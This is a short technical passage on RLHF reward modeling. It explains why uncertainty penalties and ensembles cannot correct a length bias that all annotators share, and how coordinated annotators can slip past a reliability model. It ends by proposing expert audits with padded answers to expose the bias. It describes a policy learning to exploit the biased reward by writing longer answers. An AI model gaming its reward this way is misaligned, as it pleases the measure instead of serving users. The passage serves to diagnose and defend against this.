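An uncertainty penalty can't correct a mistake that all annotators make. Suppose they compare 10,000 pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, and everyone favours the longer answer as if its reward were higher by 1. The posterior for that gap has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Even a penalty of $k = 3$ standard deviations removes only 0.07, so the policy still learns to write longer answers. Ensemble members don't disagree about this preference either, because they all learn it from the same labels.

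A reliability model can make gaming worse. An annotator who isn't misled by length chooses evenly between two equally good answers, so the model treats them as a random clicker. If a coordinated group passes as reliable, its labels also produce a narrow posterior, so the responses the group promotes receive almost no uncertainty penalty.

The developer needs evidence from outside the annotator pool to find such an error. The developer can, for example, pad some answers without adding content and have trained experts compare them with the originals. With 200 comparisons, the measured share of experts' choices that favor the padded version is accurate to within about seven percentage points. A share near 50% would reveal the bias if the reward model predicts 73%.
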